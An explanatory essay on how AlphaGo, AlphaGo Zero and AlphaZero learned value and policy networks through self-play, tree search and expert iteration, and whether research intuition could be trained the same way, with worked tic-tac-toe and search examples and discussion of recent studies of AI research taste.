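# Learned Value Functions in Game-Playing AI as a Model for Research Intuition

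## Research intuition and the comparison with game-playing AI

AlphaGo is a computer program that DeepMind built in the mid-2010s to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one. Go had been hard for computers for decades because a game has far too many possible continuations to search. AlphaGo used neural networks that judge a position and suggest moves in a single pass, without playing the game out. Its successor AlphaZero (2017) learned to do the same in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, by playing against itself.

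Experienced scientists also sense whether a proposal will lead somewhere well before they could give a full argument. Several researchers now ask whether a machine could acquire this intuition the way AlphaGo acquired its feel for Go. AI systems can already generate ideas, run experiments and write papers largely on their own, but *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of research proposals written by language models, points out that good execution matters only when the research is worth doing.

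### What researchers mean by taste

This feel is usually called research taste. *Research Taste* (Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, 2025) defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results, all of which can involve hours of deliberation. Research intuition is the quick part of taste, a judgment of how promising an idea, experiment or direction is, made without working it through.

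Suppose a program learning Go by playing against itself has stopped improving, and its developer has one day of computing left. One experiment would try several learning rates, which set how much each training step adjusts the network. Another would prevent the program from resigning in one game out of ten and check whether its play recovers. The first would almost certainly produce a tidy curve and perhaps a small gain. The second makes sense only if the developer has a hunch about the cause. A program that always resigns early gets no training data from the ends of lost games, so it may become worse at evaluating late positions, which would mislead any search that relies on those evaluations. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern AI tools, described this failure and remedy to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026). A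 developer with good intuition would be drawn to the second experiment before being able to justify it.

That developer has already chosen a problem. Deciding whether to spend a year on Go programs is a different judgment with much slower feedback, and skill at one doesn't guarantee skill at the other. *TasteVal* isolates the choice of experiments. The model under test receives a fixed problem in AI research, proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with the best attempts of 24 human experts on eight such problems. The experts' attempts took 2.3 times as much computing time as the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

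*IdeaTaste* compared over 90,000 proposals by language-model agents, written from the literature of a research area up to 2025, with the papers that the same community published in 2026. The agents fell well short. They had less trouble finding the directions that researchers went on to work on than turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued. This result is compatible with that of *TasteVal*, because *IdeaTaste* measures proposals against what a community chose to do, which may not have been the best use of its time, whereas *TasteVal* scores what an experiment achieved.

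How promising an experiment is depends on more than its chance of success. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to propose small experiments based on recent papers, forecast their outcomes and rank them, then had other agents attempt all 415. Kanke points out that an experiment of this kind is useful only if its outcome is not obvious in advance, so predicting whether it will succeed is different from judging whether it is worth running. The models were only modestly good at judging which experiments were worth running. Their first choices matched the most valued experiment more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that they did better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first.

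### States, policies and values in tic-tac-toe

The comparison with games uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough to illustrate all of them. In the position below, it is X's turn.

```
O O .
X X O
. X .
```

The *state* is everything that affects what can happen next. Here, that means the marks on the board and whose turn it is. In Go, it also includes some of the game's history, because the rules forbid certain repetitions. An *action* is a choice available to the player, in this case one of three empty squares. The *terminal outcome* is the result that ends the game and determines its score, for example 1 if X wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if O wins. One number is enough for both players because tic-tac-toe is a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

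A *policy* gives each possible action a probability in a given state. The simplest policy picks among the empty squares at random. A *rollout* is one simulated continuation, played to the end or to a cut-off. Only six rollouts are possible from this position:

| X takes | O's reply and the result | Average if O replies at random | Result if O replies perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| top right | bottom left: draw; bottom right: X wins | ½ | 0 |
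| bottom left | top right: O wins; bottom right: X wins | 0 | −1 |
| bottom right | top right: O wins; bottom left: draw | −½ | −1 |

The *value function* maps a state to its expected final result, given who or what will make the remaining choices. If *π(a)* is the probability that X's policy assigns to action *a*, and *q(a)* is the average result after that action, then the value of the state is the sum of *π(a)q(a)* over the available actions. When both sides play at random, the value is ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−½) = 0. If X always takes the top right corner and O still plays at random, the value rises to ½. Against an O that never errs, the same move is worth 0. The same position can therefore have different values, depending on who plays the rest of the game.

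*Self-play* is training in which a program learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. A beginner program plays random games on both sides, labels every position with the final result, and averages the labels for each position. It then shifts its policy towards the moves with better averages and plays again. Its opponent also improves because it is the same program. Once O has learned to complete the top row whenever it can, the value of X's move to the bottom left drops from 0 to −1, and X stops playing it. O in turn learns to answer the top right corner with the bottom left. The value of the position settles at 0, a draw, without any human input beyond the rules.

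For tic-tac-toe, a simple table can hold all these averages, since there are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the board. Go starts with 361 possible moves, and a game played to the end can last about 300 moves, so Jang gives a rough upper bound of 361³⁰⁰ continuations. Almost every position in the middle of a game is therefore new, and a table of past averages is useless. A *value network*, a neural network trained to estimate the value function in a single pass, instead estimates the value of a new position from its similarity to others. AlphaGo combined such a network with a policy network and *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations step by step and runs more simulations on the promising ones.

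### The argument from games to research

With these terms the comparison can be set out as an argument:

1. A strong player's feel for a position is a prediction of the final result.
2. Neural networks learned to make that prediction, from search and self-play.
3. A researcher's feel for an idea or an experiment is also a prediction of results.
4. So a network could learn research intuition in the same way.

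For the first step, Jang points to how people end a game of Go. Strong players stop dozens of moves before the board is full, because both can see who has won. In Jang's account, a player who glances at the board and resigns is in effect running a value network, which compresses a huge number of possible continuations into a few seconds of looking. Jang is most impressed by how little machinery the second step took, since about ten layers of a neural network can stand in for a search that no computer could complete.

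Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a version of the third step in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, without waiting for checkmate. Similarly, a program working on a problem in mathematics or coding might conclude after a thousand steps that its approach is unpromising. That conclusion could already serve as a training signal for the decision, a thousand steps earlier, to try the approach. Without a value function, the program learns nothing until it completes a solution and receives a grade. Sutskever expected value functions to make training more efficient, but thought that anything they achieve is possible without them, only more slowly.

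The fourth step combines two claims: that a machine can learn research intuition, and that it can do so by the method that worked in games. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) addresses the first claim with a model called Scientific Judge, which learned to identify research ideas with high potential impact. It did this better than strong language models, including on papers from later years and in fields outside its training. But it learned from how the research community had received published papers rather than from self-play.

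The method itself relied on four conditions that board games meet:

- The rules are fixed and known, so a program can work out exactly what position each move will produce.
- Simulation is cheap, so a program can play millions of games in the time a person needs for a few.
- Every game ends in an unambiguous outcome, which a computer can score without anyone's opinion.
- An opponent is always ready, because a copy of the program can take the other side and improves at the same pace.

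### Who draws the comparison, and with what reservations

In a conversation that Lex Fridman published as *Transcript for Terence Tao* (2025), the mathematician Terence Tao said that AlphaZero had in some sense developed a sense of smell for whether a position is good for white or black, without being able to explain why. A similar sense in mathematics would help an AI judge whether splitting a problem in two makes the parts easier than the whole. Usually they are harder. Tao thought an AI with this sense might begin to compete with human mathematicians, but he did not see how to give it one, partly because of the available data. Mathematicians publish the conjectures that held up but seldom record those that seemed reasonable at first and then had to be changed, so the literature contains few failed attempts for an AI to learn from.

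Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, uses the analogy in the other direction, to explain how people acquire research taste. A new researcher's intuition is like an untrained network in that it starts out poor and needs many varied examples to improve, but research provides few examples, and slowly. Researchers may learn within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed, but finding out whether the idea behind it was good can take months, and whether a whole research direction was a good choice can take years. Nanda therefore expects intuition about experiments to develop much earlier than intuition about problems.

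Nanda then advises on how to learn more from scarce data. A mentor's opinions work like labelled examples, and a student learns most by guessing the mentor's answer before asking for it. Published papers provide more examples, but the selection is biased because it leaves out failures. Researchers can also learn more from a finished project than whether it succeeded, if they ask which decisions caused the result. Nanda is describing human learners and does not claim that a machine could get its examples from self-play.

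The shortage may be even worse for the largest strategic questions. In March 2026 Tao told Patel that science has had only one history, with perhaps a hundred turning points, which is too little evidence to establish what a good research strategy looks like. Comparing a million alien civilizations would help. Since that isn't possible, Tao suggested using small artificial worlds in which simple AIs develop their own strategies for very basic problems, such as arithmetic.

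Jang's *AutoGo* (2026), a public code base for training a Go program from scratch, is built in that spirit, with Go as the small world. Jang explains that the project's real subject is automating the researcher who trains the program. Go suits the purpose because data is easy to generate and results come fast, while the work still requires many of the skills used in other AI research, from training networks to running many machines at once. The intuition that matters here is that of the AI agent that decides how to train the Go network. The agent could practise predicting whether a change to the training method will help, or how often the resulting program will win, and actual games would then check the prediction. Jang hopes that skills learned this way will carry over to fields such as robotics or biology.

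Patel objected that Go games cannot show which research matters. He argued that in 2015 no automatic procedure would have picked out the paper on scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI models with more computing power and data) from other papers with plots. Jang conceded that deep learning's supporters had to persist for decades against expert advice, and that it is an open question how to give a machine useful feedback earlier in such a process. He offered only what he called a "non-rigorous argument" that work on games transfers to other areas. DeepMind's researchers spent years on games and now build good language models, so presumably something carried over. Patel replied that people had once blamed Google's slow start in language models on its attachment to older approaches, and Jang agreed that the question was still unsettled.

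## How AlphaGo's value network learned to judge positions

AlphaGo's value network was the last in a series of models, and it learned from games that the earlier ones had played. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the whole sequence, including a first attempt at the value network that failed for a reason that matters to anyone training a model on research records.

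### A policy from human games, then from self-play

DeepMind's team first trained a 13-layer neural network to imitate strong human players, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, a website where people play Go. The network gave every legal move a probability, and training raised the probability of the move the human chose. On positions held back for testing, the move it rated most probable matched the human's 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier network from another group. The team also trained a much cruder policy for rollouts, where speed matters more than quality. This policy matched only 24.2% of human moves, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with the network's 3 milliseconds.

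A network trained to imitate people learns what they play, which is not always what wins. So the team copied the network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The result *z* was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each batch of games, training shifted the network's weights *ρ* in proportion to *z* × ∂log *p*(*a*|*s*)/∂*ρ* for each move *a* in each position *s*. This made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. It also discouraged good moves that happened to be played in lost games, an error that averages out only over many games. The team ran 1.28 million of them in a day. The trained copy beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move and the network ran none.

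### A network that predicts the winner

The value network has almost the same structure as the policy network but outputs a single number *v* between −1 and 1. This number estimates the expected result when AlphaGo's strongest policy plays both sides from the given position. The result under perfect play would be the ideal target, but nobody can compute it for Go.

The team trained the network to minimize the squared error (*z* − *v*(*s*))², where *z* is the game's result for the player to move (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and *v*(*s*) is the network's prediction from position *s*. If the network predicts 0.6, the squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if that player wins and (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56 if that player loses. The training data contains only wins and losses, but the network learns to predict values in between because the squared error is smallest at the average result. If the player to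 move wins three out of four games from positions of a certain kind, the average squared error is ¾(1 − *v*)² + ¼(−1 − *v*)², which is lowest at *v* = ½, the average result of those games.

Some positions are much easier to judge than others. Jang points out that an almost empty board is about even and a nearly full one is easy to score, so positions in the middle of the game are the difficult ones. A network can learn to judge late positions first, and search can then use those values to evaluate earlier ones. Jang says that on a small 9×9 board, even 50,000 games of random play are enough to learn a fairly good value function.

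### Why the first attempt memorized its games

The team trained the network on complete human games, the obvious source of data, and labelled each position with the winner of its game. The average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, prints these figures next to its own, which it divides by four so that errors run from 0 to 1. If both sets use that scale, the first value network did worse on new games than a network that rated every position as even, which would score 0.25.

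The cause was that the examples were not independent. The collection's 29.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games, an average of about 184 per game. Neighbouring positions differed by a single stone, and every position in a game had the same result, so the collection held only 160,000 independent results. A network can lower its training error on such data by learning to recognize a game, perhaps from an odd arrangement of stones in one corner, and recalling who won. This doesn't help it judge positions in games it has never seen.

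To fix this, the team generated over 30 million new positions, each from a different self-play game. For each game, the computer drew a random move number *U* between 1 and 450. The imitation network played the first *U* − 1 moves, the computer made one legal move at random, and the stronger self-play policy then played both sides to the end. The training set included only the position right after the random move and the game's final result. The opening phase and the random move added variety to the positions. Because the strong policy played every move after that, each result was an unbiased sample of the value the network was supposed to learn.

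| What the network trained on | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete human games, winner only | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Self-play, one position per game | 0.226 | 0.234 |
| Human games, winner and next move (AlphaGo Zero paper) | 0.177 | 0.185 |

The number of positions hardly changed, but the number of separate game results rose almost 190-fold. Test error fell from 0.37 to 0.234, though this is not a clean comparison because one test used human games and the other used self-play. The gap between training and test error is a better guide, and it shrank from 0.18 to 0.008. Training error rose, as one would expect once the network could no longer score well by memorization.

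The table's last row shows a different remedy, in which the AlphaGo Zero team returned to human games but trained a single network to predict both the winner and the human's next move, with a weight of only 0.01 on predicting the winner. This nearly eliminated the memorization. All positions in a game share the same winner, but nearly every one has a different next move, so features that merely identify the game help little with predicting moves, which is most of what this network has to learn.

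Research records have the same structure as the human games, probably in a more extreme form. An archive of 1,000 finished projects, each with 200 notes, plots and drafts labeled with the project's eventual success or failure, would contain 200,000 examples but only 1,000 results. A network could reach a low training error by recognizing a data set's name or an author's habits and recalling how the project turned out. If the developers split the archive's items at random, notes from the same project would end up in both the training and test sets, and the network could rely on the same recall during the test. To catch this, the developers would have to hold back whole projects for testing.

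The remedies are not equally practical for research. Taking one note per project would leave only 1,000 examples. AlphaGo's team could discard the other positions in each game because it could generate 30 million more games, but no laboratory can run 30 million projects to build a training set. Training the network on a second task looks more practical. Since a project contains many experiments, the network might predict the result of each one as well as the project's outcome. But experiments within a project also resemble each other, so the gain could be smaller than in Go.

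### How the search uses both networks

A typical Go game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal moves per position, which gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. The policy network reduces the number of moves the search considers at each turn, and the value network reduces how far ahead it has to look. If a program considered only the five most plausible moves at each turn, 5¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁰⁵ sequences would remain. If it considered every move but stopped after ten and used the value network to estimate the result, there would be 250¹⁰ ≈ 10²⁴. Doing both leaves 5¹⁰, just under ten million.

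AlphaGo does not apply fixed limits like these. Its Monte Carlo tree search works out where to look as it goes, by repeating four steps:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest score at each turn until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds the new position's legal moves to the tree, each with a prior probability *P* from the policy network.
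3. Evaluation: the value network estimates the new position. AlphaGo also plays one fast rollout to the end and averages the two numbers.
4. Backup: the program carries this estimate back along the path. Every move on the path gains one visit, *N*, and an updated average value, *Q*. The sign flips from one turn to the next, because the game is zero-sum.

The score in the selection step comes from a formula called PUCT:

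score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √(total visits) / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is larger when the policy network assigns the move a higher probability and shrinks each time the search visits the move. The constant *c* sets the weight of the bonus.

In this example, a position has three moves, with priors of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, and *c* = 1. The estimates are invented, but the scores follow from the formula. All scores start at zero, so the search begins with A, the move with the highest prior.

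| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Estimate | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 | A: 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.4 | A: −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 | B: 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.5 | B: 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B | +0.4 | B: 0.4 |

In the second simulation, A scores 0.2 + 0.6 × √1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so the search follows it again and gets one move further. There it finds a strong reply for the opponent, and A's average drops below zero. The search then switches to B. If B's average stayed at 0.4, the search would follow B through the tenth simulation and return to A in the eleventh, because A's bonus grows while the search follows other moves. After ten simulations, B would have eight visits and A two. AlphaGo plays the most visited move, which is less sensitive to a single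 outlying estimate than the move with the highest average. It would therefore choose B, whereas the policy network alone would have chosen A.

The search has not visited C even once by then. Skipping moves that the policy rates low saves time, but it can also make the search miss a good move that the policy underrates. During training, AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the priors of the current position's moves so that the search may try any of them.

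Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo played better with move priors from the imitation network than with priors from the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy was the stronger player. They suspected that this was because humans pick from a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. The value network, however, worked better when it was trained on the self-play policy's games. If research is similar, the model that proposes directions and the model that judges them may need different training.

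The same paper measures each part's contribution by removing it and running a tournament. On the Elo scale used, a lead of 230 points corresponds to winning 79% of games. The complete program on one machine reached 2,890. Without the value network, using rollouts alone to evaluate positions, it fell to 2,416. With only crude priors in place of the policy network, it fell to 2,077. Removing the rollouts and keeping the value network gave 2,177, so in 2016 the network could not yet replace playing games out. However, one evaluation by the value network came close to the accuracy of rollouts by the strong self-play policy, with 15,000 times less computation.

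### One network, no human games

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and never saw a human game. One network produced both outputs, the move probabilities **p** and the value *v*, and there were no rollouts to the end of the game. For each move in self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, and turned the visit counts into search probabilities **π**. When the game was over, it trained on the loss

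*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared error from before. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and the third discourages large weights. In the example above, ten simulations would give search probabilities of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so training would push the network's 0.6 for A down and its 0.3 for B up. The next search would then start from the corrected priors. This training loop is known as expert iteration.

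AlphaGo Zero also dropped the rule of one position per game and drew its training examples from all positions in the latest 500,000 games. The shared network and the steady supply of new games presumably limited memorization. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games.

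Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. But the self-taught player became the stronger of the two within 24 hours of training, and its network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. Ranking the two players by how well they predicted professionals' moves would have put the weaker one first. *IdeaTaste* could misrank research proposals in the same way.

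AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. Because those games can end in a draw, its value output estimates the expected result instead of the chance of winning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that training used 800 simulations per move over 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. A longer account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018), describes a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

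Earlier chess programs had used neural networks to evaluate positions, but these had not matched fast handcrafted formulas. The 2017 paper attributes this to the search method. Conventional chess programs assume that each side picks the move with the best estimate, so one badly overrated position can determine which move the program chooses. Monte Carlo tree search averages the estimates for many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out. Averaging does not remove a mistake that the network repeats in every similar position.

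The method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. The designers also had to supply some knowledge. For AlphaGo Zero, they list the exact rules, an unambiguous scoring method, the grid layout of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting it changes nothing. AlphaZero did not use the symmetries but still needed the exact rules. DeepMind's later program MuZero reduced that need by learning its own model of the game.

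### How much judgment fits into a single pass

The AlphaGo Zero team also tested the network from the 40-day run without search. The network chose the move with the highest probability and reached an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search and five seconds per move.

The lower rating is still impressive. Fan Hui, the European champion who lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in 2015, had a rating of 2,908. The version of AlphaGo that beat him ran on 176 graphics processors and is rated 3,144 on the same scale. Within two years, a network using a single pass and no search came within 90 points of that version, which had relied on a large search.

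But the network still played far worse without search. It rated 2,130 points below the full program, which, taken literally, means it would win about one game in 200,000 against it. In the 2016 tournament, the policy network alone had rated 1,517 and the full program on one machine 2,890, a gap of 1,373. The hardware and the search had changed by 2017, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that search became less useful as the network's judgment improved. The raw network's rating also reflects only its choice of moves, because its value estimates are not used without search.

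The rules were the only information the search had that the network lacked. The search gained those 2,130 points by applying the network's quick evaluations to thousands of possible future positions, which it could construct without error from the rules. A researcher has no such rules for experiments, so planning three experiments ahead means guessing the results of the first two.

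## How expert iteration turns search into fast judgment

AlphaGo Zero's network learned by imitating its search, which chose better moves than the network did alone. Anthony, Tian and Barber, at University College London, independently developed the same training method and named it expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) compares it to the way people learn a game. Slow analysis of positions gradually improves a player's quick sense of which moves deserve attention, and that sense makes the next analysis more productive.

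### The apprentice and the expert

The quick part of the loop is the apprentice, a policy network. The slow part is the expert, usually a tree search that uses the apprentice to decide where to look. One round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it visited each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those visit frequencies.
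4. The new apprentice takes the old one's place inside the search, which gives a stronger expert for the next round.

If the expert visited move *a* in *n*(*s*,*a*) of its *n*(*s*) simulations from position *s*, and the apprentice gives that move probability *π*(*a*|*s*), the loss in the third step is

*L*(policy) = −Σₐ [*n*(*s*,*a*)/*n*(*s*)] log *π*(*a*|*s*)

AlphaGo Zero's loss contains the same term. A second output, *V*(*s*), estimates the probability of winning. With *z* = 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, its loss is

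*L*(value) = −*z* log *V*(*s*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *V*(*s*))

Anthony and colleagues needed more than 100,000 independent game results to train the value output without severe memorization. They didn't have enough computation to generate that many games with the expert, so they used games played by the apprentice. AlphaGo Zero used roughly 100,000 times as much training computation and could learn from the expert's games.

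Progress in each round depends on how much better the expert plays than the apprentice, which limits what there is to learn, and on how much of that advantage the new apprentice learns.

### What the loop achieved in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White the left edge to the right. On a 9×9 board, Anthony and colleagues began with a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without a neural network. They trained an apprentice on 100,000 of the search's decisions, then on 300,000 more in positions that successive apprentices had reached. The final apprentice played roughly as well as the tree search, winning 87 of 162 games against it without doing any search.

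Putting this apprentice inside the search produced a much larger gain. The combined player won 97% of its games against the plain search, although the network halved the search speed. Doubling the plain search's simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

The team then compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, the method AlphaGo's developers used to train their self-play policy on wins and losses. Starting from the same network and over five runs each, expert iteration learned faster, reached a higher level of play and improved steadily. Adding the value output made it stronger still, and apprentices from late in training comfortably beat experts from earlier on.

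The outside baseline was MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion with handcrafted rules for discarding bad moves. The trained player won 75.3% of games when both used the same number of simulations, 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move, over six times what the trained player used. The team could not obtain MoHex 2.0, a newer version that was about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board.

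### The link to policy iteration

Expert iteration is a variant of policy iteration, a method that alternates between two steps: estimating the value of each action under the current policy, and shifting the policy towards actions with higher values. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, state the condition under which this must help. Let *Q*(*s*,*a*) be the exact average result of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the old policy *π* from then on. A new policy *π*′ is at least as good as *π* if, in every state,

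Σₐ *π*′(*a*|*s*) *Q*(*s*,*a*) ≥ Σₐ *π*(*a*|*s*) *Q*(*s*,*a*)

By the inequality, using *π*′ for the first move and *π* for the rest is no worse than using *π* throughout. The same reasoning applies to switching the second move to *π*′, and so on to the end. In a game, this argument assumes that the opponent's play stays fixed, which is not true in self-play.

Ordinary policy iteration looks for a better next move and assumes the old policy afterwards, while a tree search also improves the moves that follow. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this matters by training Hex players with different experts. One expert compared first moves but played out every simulation with the unchanged apprentice, which amounts to ordinary policy iteration. The final player trained with this expert lost to MoHex 2.0 by 540 games to 108. Another expert had no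 tree but briefly retrained part of the apprentice during each search, which improved the later moves too. The player trained with it beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273. An expert with a tree did better still, but the tree is evidently not essential.

In one training run from the 2019 study, a tree search with 800 simulations was 481 Elo points stronger than the raw network near the start, 244 halfway through and 171 at the end. As the gap narrowed, the network had less left to learn from the search. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's search kept an enormous lead, probably because Go is harder. In Hex, the search's final lead was also larger on a larger board. For players that Anthony and colleagues trained by AlphaZero's method, it was 123 points on a 9×9 board and 269 on a 13×13 board.

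### Why search labels teach more than final results

Jang imagines two equally strong versions of a program that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 to 49 because, in a single game, it happened to find a better move. Training on the winners' moves reinforces that move together with thousands that made no difference. A search, by contrast, can provide a training target for each of the 30,000 positions. Lost games are useful too, because the search can find a better move even in a position from which the player went on to lose.

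Patel compares the two kinds of feedback in bits. If a network assigns probability *p* to the right answer, seeing that answer supplies −log₂ *p* bits. Learning only whether its own attempt was right supplies, on average, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. When *p* = 1/1,000, seeing the answer supplies about 10 bits and learning only whether the attempt was right supplies about 0.011, a ratio of almost 900. When *p* = ½, both supply one bit.

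Self-play between equals is at that favourable point, so the result of a game provides up to one bit of information. The search labels can add much more. In the three-move example from the account of AlphaGo's search, ten simulations changed the network's probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.8 and 0. This correction measures 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.8 bits. A game with 200 such corrections would supply about 160 bits, but the useful amount would be smaller because neighbouring positions overlap.

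The labels are also distributions rather than single moves. Jang suggests retraining a Go network on only the move the search selected, to see how much the full distribution contributes. Anthony and colleagues had already made this comparison in Hex. Their two networks failed to predict the search's chosen move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions, but the one trained on the full distribution was 50 Elo points stronger (±13). A distribution shows which errors matter little, such as confusing two moves that the search visited almost equally often.

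Expert iteration also doesn't have to start from a success. A program that learns only from final results has nothing to learn from if it fails at a long task every time, but an expert only has to prefer one step to another. At the start of AlphaZero's training, though, the search has no useful values, and as Patel observes, the network is mainly learning to predict who wins. Jang recommends checking the value estimates before using much computation on search.

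However, more bits are not always better. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that language models learn quickly from pass-or-fail rewards and less well from imitating their own successful attempts, even though imitation supplies far more bits. It proposes that the few bits in a reward concern the real objective, while most of the bits in a transcript concern wording that hardly affects success. Search labels are open to a similar objection, because the 160 bits describe what the search prefers, and only the final result shows whether those preferences win games.

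### When the search is worse than the guess

Jang calls the improvement from search a heuristic because too few simulations or badly wrong values can spoil it. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant that changes how the search picks and compares moves so that improvement is guaranteed even with few simulations. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a guarantee is unusual among variants of tree search. But no way of choosing moves can make up for badly wrong values.

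Suppose a position has two moves. A leads to an average result of +0.4 and B to −0.4. The apprentice already leans the right way, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The value network judges A correctly but overrates every position after B at +0.8, perhaps because it takes a doomed group of stones to be safe. Running AlphaGo's selection formula for 20 simulations, with *c* = 1, gives these labels:

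| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | True average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice's guess | 0.70 | 0.30 | +0.16 |
| Search with correct values | 0.95 | 0.05 | +0.36 |
| Search that overrates B | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.16 |

Training on the last row would turn a decent guess into a bad one. A longer search would make the guess even worse, since 2,000 simulations would put about 96% of the visits on B.

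Such errors occur even in tic-tac-toe. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero until it played the game perfectly, then checked its value estimates in every legal position. In some positions the policy chose a winning move while the value output confidently predicted a loss. Good play had hidden these errors, which were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never reached in training.

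In the two-move example, real results can correct the overestimate of B. The apprentice plays B more often, those games go badly, and the estimate falls towards −0.4. But this only works if the games are played out. In self-play, the opponent uses the same network, so it also rates B as winning and may resign. The program then records a win for B, which reinforces the error. This is another reason to forbid resignation in some games. Correction can also be slow, because a game supplies a policy target for every position but only one independent result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) identifies this shortage of results as something that slows AlphaZero's learning.

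### A research version of the loop

In the earlier example of the developer whose Go program has stopped improving, the apprentice would be a model that reads the project's notes and results and gives each candidate experiment a probability, say 0.7 for trying new learning rates and 0.3 for preventing resignation in some games. It might also predict how much the program will eventually improve. The expert would be any slower process that reaches better probabilities, such as 0.2 and 0.8 for the same two experiments. The next apprentice would learn to produce those probabilities immediately, and would then help the expert decide which options to examine in the next project.

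Imitation and the reuse of a better apprentice carry over to research fairly easily. The guarantee of improvement is lost in the second step, when the expert evaluates the options, and how it is lost depends on what plays the expert:

| Expert | What it adds to the first guess | Why the label may be no better |
|---|---|---|
| Longer analysis | Consequences of what is already known | It predicts results instead of observing them |
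| Small experiments | Measured results | They may not carry over to the full-sized system |
| Many parallel attempts | Results of whole projects | Chance dominates when attempts are few |

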